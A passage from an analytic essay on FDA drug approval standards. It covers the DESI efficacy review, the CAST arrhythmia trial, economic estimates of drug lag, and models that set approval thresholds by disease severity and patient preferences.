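The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose specialist panels reviewed the evidence for each claim on each label. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) includes a 2016 letter in which the FDA summarized the results for congressional staff. The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. It had not found the remaining 1,175 or so, about a third, effective for any use. The FDA estimates that each reviewed product had about five identical or similar ones on the market, so the findings affected many more drugs than the panels examined.

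*Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970) describes the work of the two panels that reviewed about 300 heart and blood pressure products. In several categories the panels found no well-designed controlled trials, and the supporting data was often a few testimonials. More than 50 products contained crude or partly purified extracts of *Rauwolfia*, a plant used to treat high blood pressure, although the pure active ingredient was available. Some combined the extract with vitamins or a sedative, which Freis attributed to "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance." But the evidence for digitalis, many blood pressure drugs and many diuretics was good or excellent.

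Some of the third of drugs that failed the review probably worked but lacked data, which makes them false rejections. The FDA's formal verdict is that a drug lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, which does not show that the drug is useless. Many companies had never needed to collect such evidence. Where trials were missing, the heart panels relied on published reports and their own clinical experience.

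Peltzman objected on different grounds, arguing that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs by mistake before 1962, they would have prescribed them less as they gained experience. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that patients had wasted little money on drugs that did not work.

That conclusion depends on doctors being able to tell whether a drug works, and Freis gives a reason to doubt that they can. In one careful trial of long-acting pills for angina, half the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months. None of the pills did better than the placebo. A doctor who prescribed one of them would have seen many patients improve and had no reason to stop. We would expect steady demand if the drugs worked, but also if they didn't and nobody could tell.

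The economist Gary Becker argued in 2004 that the FDA should go back to requiring proof only of safety. In a passage reproduced in *Quotations*, a page on a website critical of the FDA, he accepts that some patients would try useless treatments, but says they can now find far more reliable health information than in 1962. They can, but much of that information comes from the trials that the efficacy rule requires. The antidepressant figures also suggest that more reading would not have corrected doctors' mistaken impression.

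The review also shows how hard it is to remove a product that is already on sale. When the FDA tried to withdraw Panalba, a popular Upjohn drug that reviewers had called hazardous, the company sued to keep it on the market, as Mintz (1969) reported in *Science*. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency did not issue its final decision on pentaerythritol tetranitrate, a long-acting angina drug, until 2020. The agency still lists the case of extended-release nitroglycerin pills as open, and it lets companies sell drugs while their cases are pending. Because approval was the status quo for these drugs, weak evidence was enough to keep them on sale for half a century.

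### Heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs in heart attack survivors, the same kind of patients whom beta-blockers help. Many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and many assumed that suppressing them would prevent deaths. The FDA approved two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, in the mid-1980s because they controlled abnormal rhythms, although nobody had shown that they helped heart attack survivors live longer.

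The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government research agency, sponsored CAST to find out. The investigators recruited survivors who had frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms. They first gave the patients active drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. Patients who responded then received either that drug or a placebo, at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The treatment had therefore already worked, as measured by extra beats, in everyone who entered the main comparison.

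The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Their full report, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, gave these results after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| | Flecainide or encainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from abnormal rhythms | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but made fatal rhythms more common, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Doctors had plausible reasons to give the same patients either these drugs or beta-blockers, and only trials that counted deaths showed which kind saved lives.

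CAST is nevertheless an awkward example for defenders of the FDA, because the agency had approved both drugs. A strict evidence threshold gives no protection when the trial measures the wrong thing. Flecainide and encainide did suppress extra beats, so they would have passed at a threshold of 2.5% or 0.5%. CAST was publicly funded and exposed their danger after they were already on sale. It strongly supports measuring survival directly when a drug is supposed to save lives. It does not justify waiting once such a trial has succeeded, which is what critics accuse the FDA of doing with beta-blockers.

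Defenders can fairly answer that a weaker rule would have let through more drugs of this kind. Under a safety-only standard, a company might not even have had to show that its drug suppressed extra beats. But the institute could have run CAST under either rule, so some of the benefit that defenders credit to approval may come from publicly funded research.

### Kennedy's reply on drug lag

Donald Kennedy, who headed the FDA from 1977 to 1979, answered the critics in *A Calm Look at Drug Lag* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1978). He argued that most of the drugs the United States lacked offered little added value. If so, the number of extra drugs available in Britain is a poor measure of how much American patients were missing. His colleague Crout had taken a similar position in 1974.

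Others made the related claim that although fewer new drugs appeared after 1962, the number of important ones had not declined. Katz describes a 1978 study in which the economist Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared this explanation with several others, including a shortage of research opportunities after the rapid progress of the 1950s. They concluded that the 1962 law was the main cause of the fall in new drugs, though not the only one.

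Kennedy may well have been right about most of the missing drugs, but the critics' estimates of deaths depend on a few exceptional ones. If 29 of 30 missing drugs added nothing and the last was as valuable as timolol, the lag would still have done great harm. Similar drugs can also be worth having. When practolol began to injure people, British doctors could switch their patients to another beta-blocker.

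### What defenders have not measured

Strict approval is justified only if the evidence and trust it produces are worth more than the lives and health lost to delay. Its defenders have seldom quantified either. Katz leaves the measurement to later research, and Danzon and Keuffel list how much evidence to require before launch among the critical unresolved issues. Kapczynski did not want the FDA to lower its standards further without a much fuller account of how reliable faster approvals had been. Advocates of looser rules can be just as vague. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026) points out that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they expected from the one-trial default.

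Gieringer estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. To prevent that many deaths, the FDA would have to keep drugs as deadly as the two in CAST from roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million patients per decade. The lower figure is believable, given how many people took practolol in Britain, a much smaller country. But few drugs are that dangerous, and the FDA approved both of the drugs in CAST.

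## The case for thresholds that vary with what is at stake

Critics and defenders of strict approval mostly argue about whether the FDA's standard is too high, but a third position is that the FDA shouldn't use one standard for every disease. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by taking a useless drug and may lose a great deal by missing one that works. For someone with a milder disease that already has good treatments, the side effects of a useless drug can be a bigger danger than missing a drug that works. A threshold of 2.5% might therefore be too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for the milder disease.

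In *Decision Analysis and FDA Drug Review*, Mendeloff asked what FDA approval should imply about the probability that a drug works. Approval could mean a 5% chance that the drug doesn't work, a 25% chance, or even that it probably doesn't work. He also asked whether the standard should differ between classes of drugs, and answered that nobody really knew. Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to calculate the standard in 2015, and published a revised version of their work with Leah Isakov in 2019.

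### The costs of the two errors

In their model, a drug is equally likely to have a benefit of known size or to cause only side effects. *N* people have the disease, and the trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to another *n*. A false approval harms the health of each person with the disease by an amount *a*, and a false rejection harms it by *b*.

| | Cost if refused | Cost if approved | Cost of the trial itself |
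|---|---|---|---|
| Useless drug | 0 | *N* × *a* | *n* × *a* |
| Drug that works | *N* × *b* | 0 | *n* × γ × *N* × *b* |

The last column covers harm that occurs whatever the FDA decides. If the drug is useless, the *n* patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, each additional patient delays it for everyone, and γ, set at 0.00004, represents that delay. A trial with 1,000 patients per group then does as much harm through delay as a 4% chance of rejecting a good drug.

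Write α for the chance that a useless drug passes and β for the chance that a working drug fails. Since the odds are even,

expected cost = ½ × (*N* *a* α + *n* *a*) + ½ × (*N* *b* β + γ *n* *N* *b*).

Montazerhodjat and Lo took both *a* and *b* from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. They measured the severity of a disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

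The study weights each year of disability from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. The study's formula gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, presumably because treatment for prostate cancer is good. It gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, and the model uses this value as *a* for every drug.

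### Deriving the best cut-off

Let D be the average test statistic of a drug that works, and L the value a drug's test statistic must reach for approval. Then α is the area above L under the useless drug's bell curve, which is centered on zero, and β is the area below L under the working drug's curve, which is centered on D.

Raising L slightly lowers α by an amount proportional to the height of the useless drug's curve at L, and raises β in proportion to the height of the working drug's curve there. At the best cut-off the gain and the loss are equal. With *r* = *b*/*a*, the cost of a false rejection divided by that of a false approval, this means

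exp(−L²/2) = *r* × exp(−(L − D)²/2).

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L = D/2 − ln(*r*)/D.

If the two errors are equally harmful, ln(*r*) is zero and the cut-off sits halfway between the two curves. If a false rejection is more harmful than a false approval, the cut-off is lower. This adjustment shrinks as D grows, because a large trial separates the curves so well that few drugs fall near the cut-off. If the drug is not equally likely to work or fail, *r* has to be multiplied by the odds that it works.

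The same rule answers Mendeloff's question. It amounts to approving a drug if, after the trial, its probability of working exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 58% for prostate cancer but only 9% for pancreatic cancer, so the FDA should sometimes approve drugs that probably don't work. A government could use similar reasoning to set the margin in a decision market.

### Pancreatic and prostate cancer

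The model assumes that a working drug shifts the outcome by an eighth of σ, which makes D equal to √(*n*/128). It finds the best cut-off for each trial size, then selects the size with the lowest total cost. For pancreatic cancer, that size is 1,027 patients per group, so D is about 2.83. The ratio *r* is 0.71/0.07, or about 10.1, and its logarithm is 2.32. The cut-off is therefore 1.42 − 0.82, or about 0.60. The published figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 0.587, and a useless drug would exceed it 27.9% of the time.

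For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients per group and D is about 4.34. Because *r* is about 0.71, a false approval is the worse error. The cut-off is 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25, and an ineffective drug would be approved 1.2% of the time. In their 2019 version, Isakov, Montazerhodjat and Lo report ranges for this rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

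| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Cut-off | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.587 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 0.969 | 16.64% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 1.640 | 5.05% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 1.845 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 2.221 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.252 | 1.22% |

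For 20 of the 25 diseases in the original paper, the best threshold is looser than 2.5%, and for the other five it is stricter. Loosening the threshold can also reduce harm more than tightening it. In the pancreatic trial, the usual cut-off of 1.96 would reject a working drug about 19% of the time, against 1.2% at the model's cut-off. Under the model's own weights for each kind of error, switching to its cut-off would reduce the expected harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths. Tightening the threshold in the prostate trial would reduce it by only about a fifth.

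All of these trials are large, and each gives a drug that works about a 98% chance of passing, so the model doesn't support lighter testing. A conventional trial with 80% power would need 1,005 patients per group, about as many as the pancreatic trial and less than half as many as the prostate trial. The claim that 2.5% is too lax for prostate cancer depends on the prostate trial's larger size. With 1,005 patients per group, the formula gives a best threshold of about 6.4% for prostate cancer, so the usual 2.5% would be too strict there as well.

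The heart disease row is the most relevant to the older dispute about drug lag, because the critics' highest estimates of deaths involve beta-blockers for heart attack survivors. The model's threshold for ischemic heart disease is 3.25%, barely looser than the usual one, and its trial has about 4,000 patients, as many as the practolol investigators had planned to recruit. If the FDA was too slow to approve beta-blockers, the statistical threshold was probably not the main reason.

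The pancreatic trial would be hard to run because it would have to recruit 2,054 patients, about one in eleven of the roughly 22,700 Americans living with the disease in 2010. A smaller trial would make the model even more permissive. With fewer than about 590 patients per group, the best cut-off falls below zero, so a drug could do slightly worse than the placebo and still pass.

### How far the inputs drive the answer

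The best threshold depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. For a pancreatic cancer drug, raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises Montazerhodjat and Lo's best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%, at which a useless drug would pass more often than not. The increase is partly because the best trial gets smaller.

Montazerhodjat and Lo defend even odds that a drug works as a neutral starting point but concede that the FDA usually knows more. At even odds and 80% power, the usual 2.5% threshold makes sense only if a false approval does about 4.8 times as much harm as a false rejection, and they conclude that such a threshold suits only innocuous diseases. The threshold is easier to justify when the odds are lower. If one candidate in five works, as in the earlier table of 1,000 drugs, it makes sense if the two errors are almost equally harmful.

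A less obvious assumption is that a working drug would remove the entire burden of the disease, so that a false rejection does harm equal to that whole burden. Yet the trial is designed to detect a shift of an eighth of σ, which is a small effect. A drug for pancreatic cancer might add a few months of life, and rejecting it would deprive patients of only those months.

The next table applies the formula to the pancreatic trial with 1,027 patients per group and changes the inputs.

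| Change | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Side effects are twice as bad | about 20% |
| One candidate in five works | about 14% |
| A working drug removes a tenth of the burden | about 8% |
| One candidate in five works, and a working drug removes a tenth of the burden | about 3% |

Combining the last two changes nearly eliminates the case for a special threshold, even for the deadliest disease on the list. But the table assumes a large trial throughout, and more realistic assumptions about the trial can restore much of the difference. A later version of the model for late-stage cancers assumes that a working drug for pancreatic cancer adds five months of life and that 35% of candidates work. It also counts the time needed to recruit and follow patients, which makes much smaller trials optimal, and the best threshold is 26.6%. For late-stage prostate cancer the best threshold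 is 23.3%, while thresholds for early-stage prostate cancer are between 0.9% and 1.8%, so a single figure for "prostate cancer" averages over patients in very different situations. The direction of the result for deadly diseases seems fairly secure, but the exact percentages do not.

The model also leaves out most of what defenders of strict approval care about. In the model, a useless drug does harm only through its side effects. Patients and insurers lose nothing by paying for it, no one takes it instead of something better, and doctors don't lose confidence in approved drugs. As the harm from side effects approaches zero, *r* grows without limit and the cut-off falls until every drug passes, so a harmless sugar pill would always be worth approving. That is plainly wrong, so the 0.07 has to represent all the other harms of useless medicines.

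### Whether the model understates the cost of caution

Tabarrok welcomed the 2015 paper but thinks it is too favorable to the FDA. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, he objects that the model takes the supply of drugs as fixed and so leaves out drug loss. A false rejection prevents a drug from saving lives and also discourages later research, whereas a false approval at least rewards somebody for doing research.

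A looser threshold may, however, encourage companies to test drugs that are unlikely to work. At a threshold of 2.5%, a company with worthless compounds would have to run about 40 trials on average to get one approved. At 27.9% it would need fewer than four, which could be profitable even at $150 million per trial. As more weak candidates entered trials, a given drug would be less likely to work, and the best threshold would become stricter. A looser threshold would bring in more good drugs and more bad ones, and we cannot tell from the model which effect is larger.

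Tabarrok also objects that the model ends with a single decision, even though false approvals tend to get corrected later and false rejections do not. AMX0035, a drug for ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, supports this point. In a phase 2 trial with 137 patients, it slowed the disease, with a p-value of 3%. Researchers fitted the model to that trial, assuming even odds that the drug worked, and got a best threshold of about 15%, which favored approval. The threshold stayed above 3% as long as they assumed at least a 30% chance that the drug worked.

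The FDA approved the drug in 2022. A larger trial then followed 664 patients for 48 weeks and found no significant difference from placebo (p = 0.667), according to *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a review of treatments. *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that the company withdrew the drug. At a 15% threshold and 80% power, about one approved drug in six would be useless even if half the drugs tested worked, so this one failure doesn't refute the model. But most earlier ALS drugs had failed, so assuming that half would work was probably too generous.

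The correction came within about two years because the company was already running the larger trial. Without such a trial, a useless drug can stay on the market much longer, as the FDA's review of pre-1962 drugs showed. Doctors are more likely to notice injuries than a lack of benefit. Tabarrok's argument is therefore stronger for dangerous drugs than for useless ones, and it is strongest where the FDA can make a company finish a second trial.

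His last objection is that patients differ. A disease that is mild on average severely disables some people, who would accept more risk than the average patient. He favors large trials with a low bar for approval. The FDA would then attach warnings or grade the evidence and let doctors and patients choose. The large trials, at least, match the model's recommendations.

### Thresholds based on patients' preferences

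Burden-of-disease data measure how sick people are, but not what risks they would take to get better. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a survey in which heart failure patients chose between hypothetical devices. The devices differed in how much extra life they offered, how physically limited patients would be during that time, and the risks of complications and early death. The patients' choices show how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

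The researchers then imagined a device that, if it works, gives patients one more year of life with marked physical limitations. Whether or not it works, it raises the rate of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the rate of complications by 10 points. By the patients' preferences, approving such a device if it is useless is 3.5 times as bad as rejecting it if it works. In a trial with 600 patients per group, the best threshold is 3.2%, which gives the trial 83.2% power.

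These patients worry more about false approvals than about false rejections, yet their preferences imply a slightly more permissive threshold than the usual rule, which at 80% power implies a ratio of 4.8. Critics need to show that the FDA demands more evidence than patients would choose. This study measures that difference more directly, and it is small for the average heart failure patient.

The result also changes quickly with the details of the device:

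| Change to the imagined device | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Complications rise by 5 points instead of 10 | 7.7% |
| Complications rise by 12.5 points | 1.3% |
| A working device adds 0.8 years instead of one | 0.4% |
| A working device adds 0.7 years | Reject without a trial |

Patients also disagreed with one another. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best threshold was 9.4%. A risk-averse group would not have wanted the device even if it worked, so by their preferences the FDA should reject it without a trial. This supports Tabarrok's point about differences between patients. Risk-averse patients can decline an approved device, but risk-tolerant patients cannot choose an unapproved one. That is a good reason to set the threshold closer to what the risk-tolerant group wants, but only if patients know how weak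 the evidence is.

The study covers one disease and one imaginary device. The FDA and several device manufacturers funded it, and employees of both helped write it. The manufacturers would benefit from looser thresholds, though the result of 3.2% favors them only modestly.

### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

The FDA already takes severity into account, but without a formula. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of different statistical thresholds in its four programs for speeding up drugs for serious conditions. Yet Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the agency approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 despite mixed statistical results. Comparing the model with a rigid 2.5% rule therefore exaggerates how uniform the FDA's decisions are, although the usual standard was stricter than 2.5% because the FDA used to expect two successful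 trials.

In January 2026 the agency proposed a more formal route. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine what researchers knew before a trial (the prior) with its results to give a probability that the drug works. The draft describes three ways to set the standard for success:

- The company can keep the usual limit on false approvals, typically 2.5%.
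- It can require a high enough probability that the drug works. At 98%, for example, a 2% chance remains that it doesn't.
- It can choose the standard that minimizes the expected "loss" from approving an ineffective drug or refusing an effective one, and can take into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

The last option is essentially Montazerhodjat and Lo's method. The draft covers it very briefly, gives no numbers for the losses, and would not bind the agency even in final form. The statistician Witold Więcek (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, welcomed the passage but found it hard to imagine a company designing a trial around it. A commenter on his post added that the FDA will have to treat companies consistently even though its reviewers change and bring different priors. The industry group BIO has asked for clearer rules on when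 a trial must still meet the usual error limit, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

The draft does address one weakness of even odds. The FDA suggests that when several related drugs have failed, a company could use a skeptical prior, which makes a large benefit harder to establish. This would have been sensible for ALS and would have weakened the case for AMX0035.

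Statisticians disagree about whether companies should have this much freedom. Scott Evans and three colleagues warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that Bayesian methods can weaken standards of evidence, partly because a company may choose a prior that suits it. Andrew Gelman replies in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that companies already choose much of a trial's design, and that a prior is acceptable if they justify it openly and show how much it affects the result. One of his readers thinks that the problem is a conflict of interest and that the FDA should tell companies which prior to use.

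The reader's suggestion seems right for thresholds that depend on the stakes. In the pancreatic example, moving the prior by ten percentage points nearly doubled a useless drug's chance of approval, and a company could probably argue for a change that size. The FDA also sees confidential results from many companies, so it can better judge how often such drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a board of patients, doctors, companies and officials advise on how much weight to give each of the two errors, and that the FDA make the final decision.

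## How much benefit the rules delayed or prevented

Montazerhodjat and Lo's model takes the supply of drugs as fixed, so it cannot show how many drugs a strict rule prevents. Economists have tried to measure that loss since the early 1970s. Both sides of the debate agree that fewer new drugs were introduced in the United States after 1962, but they disagree about how much of the decline the law caused and whether the missing drugs would have helped patients.

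### Peltzman's forecast

Sam Peltzman's 1973 study was a pioneering cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. An average of 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Those averages don't show how many new drugs there would have been without the law, so Peltzman forecast that number. He assumed that when demand for drugs grows, companies develop more of them after a delay. He estimated this relationship using data from 1948 to 1962, with demand measured by such things as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors, and applied it to the years after 1962. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) reports that the forecast was 41 new drugs a year and the actual number was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law.

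The forecast is almost the same as the earlier average. In *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, Klein and Tabarrok treat this agreement as support for the result. But both methods assume that nothing except the law changed the supply of new drugs, so an error in that assumption would affect both.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials objected that the decline had begun before 1962. This was true of new products that combined existing compounds, which fell from 352 a year in 1955–1958 to 239 in 1959–1962. But new chemical entities rose from 42 to 44 a year over the same period.

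Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain and found that American introductions of new drugs had fallen 54% relative to British ones. If American introductions had followed the British trend, there would have been about 35 a year, somewhat fewer than he forecast.

### Whether the missing drugs were useless

Congress wanted the rules to reduce the number of ineffective new drugs. To check whether they did, Peltzman used the judgments of hospitals, of panels employed by state welfare agencies, and of the American Medical Association's drug council. These suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Drugs that the association called ineffective were more common before 1963, but they made up a slightly larger share of sales afterward.

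This seems to conflict with the official review of older drugs, which found no effective use for about a third of products. Much of the difference is probably because the review covered every kind of product, including mixtures such as *Rauwolfia* with vitamins, whereas Peltzman looked at new compounds. A company could sell one sound compound in several dubious mixtures.

Sales figures also suggest that the drugs lost to the law were not all minor. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that the 233 new drugs introduced in 1957–1961 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales, while the 76 introduced in 1967–1971 accounted for 5.5%. The average new drug's share fell slightly, from about 0.09% to 0.07%. If only the least useful drugs had disappeared, that average should have risen.

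But sales measure what doctors prescribe, which is not always what works. Peltzman told the Senate hearings that a drug with real scientific merit ought to sell better than average. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired them, responded by citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman's claim is likely to hold for drugs with obvious effects, but less likely to hold for drugs like the long-acting angina pills, which seemed to help patients but did no better than a placebo.

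The FDA maintained that important drugs had continued to appear at a steady rate. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) includes four FDA assessments of which drugs were important, and they differ widely. For 1959, the 1971 assessment lists 21 important drugs and the 1974 assessment lists four. The table shows averages calculated from each assessment.

| FDA assessment | Important drugs a year, 1955–1961 | Important drugs a year, 1963–1970 | Change |
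|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14.3 | 9.1 | −36% |
| 1972 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −19% |
| 1973 | 6.6 | 5.9 | −11% |
| 1974 | 4.1 | 4.3 | +3% |

Only the last assessment supports the FDA's claim. The others show a decline, though a much smaller one than the 60% fall in all new chemical entities. Important new drugs probably did become scarcer after 1962, but they seem to have declined less than minor ones. This partly supports Kennedy's view that most of the missing drugs added little.

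Nelson also pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman had mentioned the beta-blockers practolol and oxprenolol, but he refused to provide a list. He said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told him that his case failed without a list. That was logically unfair, since nobody can name a drug that does not exist. For the same reason, any estimate of drug loss depends on a statistical model that doctors cannot check case by case.

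### The loss expressed as a tax

Peltzman measured the cost of the law in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid for something and what they paid. For example, a patient who would have paid $10 for a $4 prescription gains $6. The sum of these gains is the area between the demand curve and the price.

Peltzman's method works only if demand reflects what drugs are worth. He inferred that it does from how steady demand stayed in the years after launch. He attributed the lower initial demand after 1962 to the law's limits on what companies could claim, and counted both this lower demand and the drugs that never appeared as losses to patients.

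According to Seidman, Peltzman put the loss from fewer drugs and less information at $300 million to $400 million a year. Higher prices for existing drugs, caused by weaker competition, cost another $50 million. In return, patients saved about $100 million by buying fewer drugs that did not work. Reason's *Drug Regulations*, a 1973 summary of Peltzman's working paper, gives a somewhat wider range for the net loss, $250 million to $500 million. Peltzman compared this loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on what Americans spent on drugs.

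Those figures imply total drug spending of about $5 billion, so the estimated saving on useless drugs was only 2% of spending. To break even, the law would have had to save 7% to 9%. Whether it did depends on how well doctors judge drugs, which is also the main disagreement over off-label prescribing. Danzon and Keuffel think Peltzman may have understated the benefits, and may have overstated the costs by blaming the law for the entire fall in new drugs.

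The "tax" leaves out safety and the delay of major advances, which Peltzman treated separately because such events are rare and hard to predict. He estimated that delaying a drug as important as streptomycin, an early treatment for tuberculosis, by two years would cost about $1 billion. Two more years of testing might prevent a disaster like thalidomide, a benefit he valued at $100 million, but he thought it at least as likely to delay a drug like streptomycin. An FDA witness objected that he had no way to put a price on the birth of a child with missing limbs.

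### British companies as a control

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins soon commented on Peltzman's method in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975), which appeared in the journal that had published his study. Peltzman had modeled the demand for drugs, and later work tried to account for supply as well. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and better methods of detecting toxicity might have made testing more expensive under any law. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought this fear would have reduced the number of risky new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

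Martin Baily had tried to separate some of these causes in 1972. He studied the number of new drugs per dollar of research, and used the number of recent discoveries to measure how far companies had exhausted their opportunities. With data up to 1969, his equation implied that the law had raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 3.8. When Grabowski and his coauthors added five more years of data, the measure of exhausted opportunities no longer had a detectable effect. The factor implied for the law rose to more than nine, so large a change that the estimate is not reliable.

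Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a control. British companies worked with the same science and the same new toxicity tests, and thalidomide had affected Britain directly. In 1963 Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. The table gives the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. It assumes that research takes five years to produce a drug.

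| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–1966 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–1970 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–1974 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–1970, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law roughly halved it.

The researchers then estimated an equation for the years 1954 to 1974,

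log(new drugs / research spending) = −0.49 − 0.85 × D − time trend,

where D is 0 before 1962 and 1 afterward. They made the trend after 1960 match the British decline of about 15% a year. The coefficient on D means that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave factors as low as 1.8. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that regulation caused more than a third of the total rise in costs, so other causes may well have mattered more.

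British figures after 1971 also suggest that proving efficacy is expensive. Once Britain adopted the requirement, its productivity fell by 58% between the last two periods in the table, compared with 26% in the United States. But American companies were moving research to Britain at the time, which makes the British decline harder to interpret.

The researchers deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the effect of the American law. American companies made 38% to 47% of British drug sales, and British companies developed many of their products partly for the American market. The law therefore probably raised costs in Britain too, and the researchers counted that increase as part of the worldwide trend.

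Other weaknesses could push the estimate in either direction. The British figures cover only two years before 1962, so one unusually good year could distort the comparison. The equation also treats all of 1962 as a year under the new law, although Congress did not pass it until October.

We can roughly convert the cost estimates into numbers of drugs by assuming that companies would have spent the same on research without the law.

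| Method | New drugs a year without the law | Drugs lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman's forecast | 41 | 25 |
| British trend in new drugs | about 35 | about 19 |
| Costs 1.8 to 2.3 times higher | 29–37 | 13–21 |

All three methods attribute a substantial loss to the law. If the loss to patients is proportional to the number of missing drugs, the last row would reduce Peltzman's tax from 5–10% to about 3–8%. But the last row leaves out any drugs lost because companies cut research in response to lower returns. The economist David Schwartzman estimated that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972, and companies would probably have done more research if it had paid better.

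### Generic drugs

Defenders of the law can answer all of these estimates by saying that it also kept out useless drugs. Mulligan's 2022 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics* avoids this objection by looking at generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The FDA has already accepted the evidence that the original drug works, and doctors have used it for years.

A company that wants to make a generic still needs the FDA's approval, and in 2015 the median application took 42 months. About a quarter of markets, and probably more, had only one generic manufacturer. The FDA found that a single generic sold for just 6% less than the branded drug, but the discount was 48% with two generics and 56% with three.

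In 2017 Scott Gottlieb, who wanted more competition, became FDA commissioner, and Congress told the agency to give priority to drugs with few manufacturers. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before Gottlieb took office to 73 a month during his two years there. Relative to other prices, retail drug prices rose 3.7% in the first period and fell 1.5% in the second. In the next two years approvals slowed to 61 a month, but prices fell another 5.1%. The earlier approvals may have taken time to affect prices, but other things were changing too, including enrollment in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

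To estimate the benefit, Mulligan assumes that all manufacturers of a drug sell identical products, and that each decides how much to make while taking the others' output as given. Each extra dollar on the price also reduces demand by the same fraction, *s*. With *n* manufacturers, the price is then

price = cost of production + 1 / (*s* × *n*).

A second manufacturer therefore halves the original company's markup, and a third manufacturer cuts it to one-third of its original level. Buyers gain, but each new manufacturer has to pay for an approval, and lower profits after a patent expires discourage companies from inventing drugs. The table shows these effects as a fraction of the patented drug's yearly profit.

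| Number of generics rises | Yearly gain from competition | Yearly rise in approval costs | Net effect over the drug's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | 0.473 | 0.412 | −0.023 |
| from 1 to 2 | 0.124 | 0.021 | +0.028 |
| from 2 to 3 | 0.049 | −0.036 | +0.031 |

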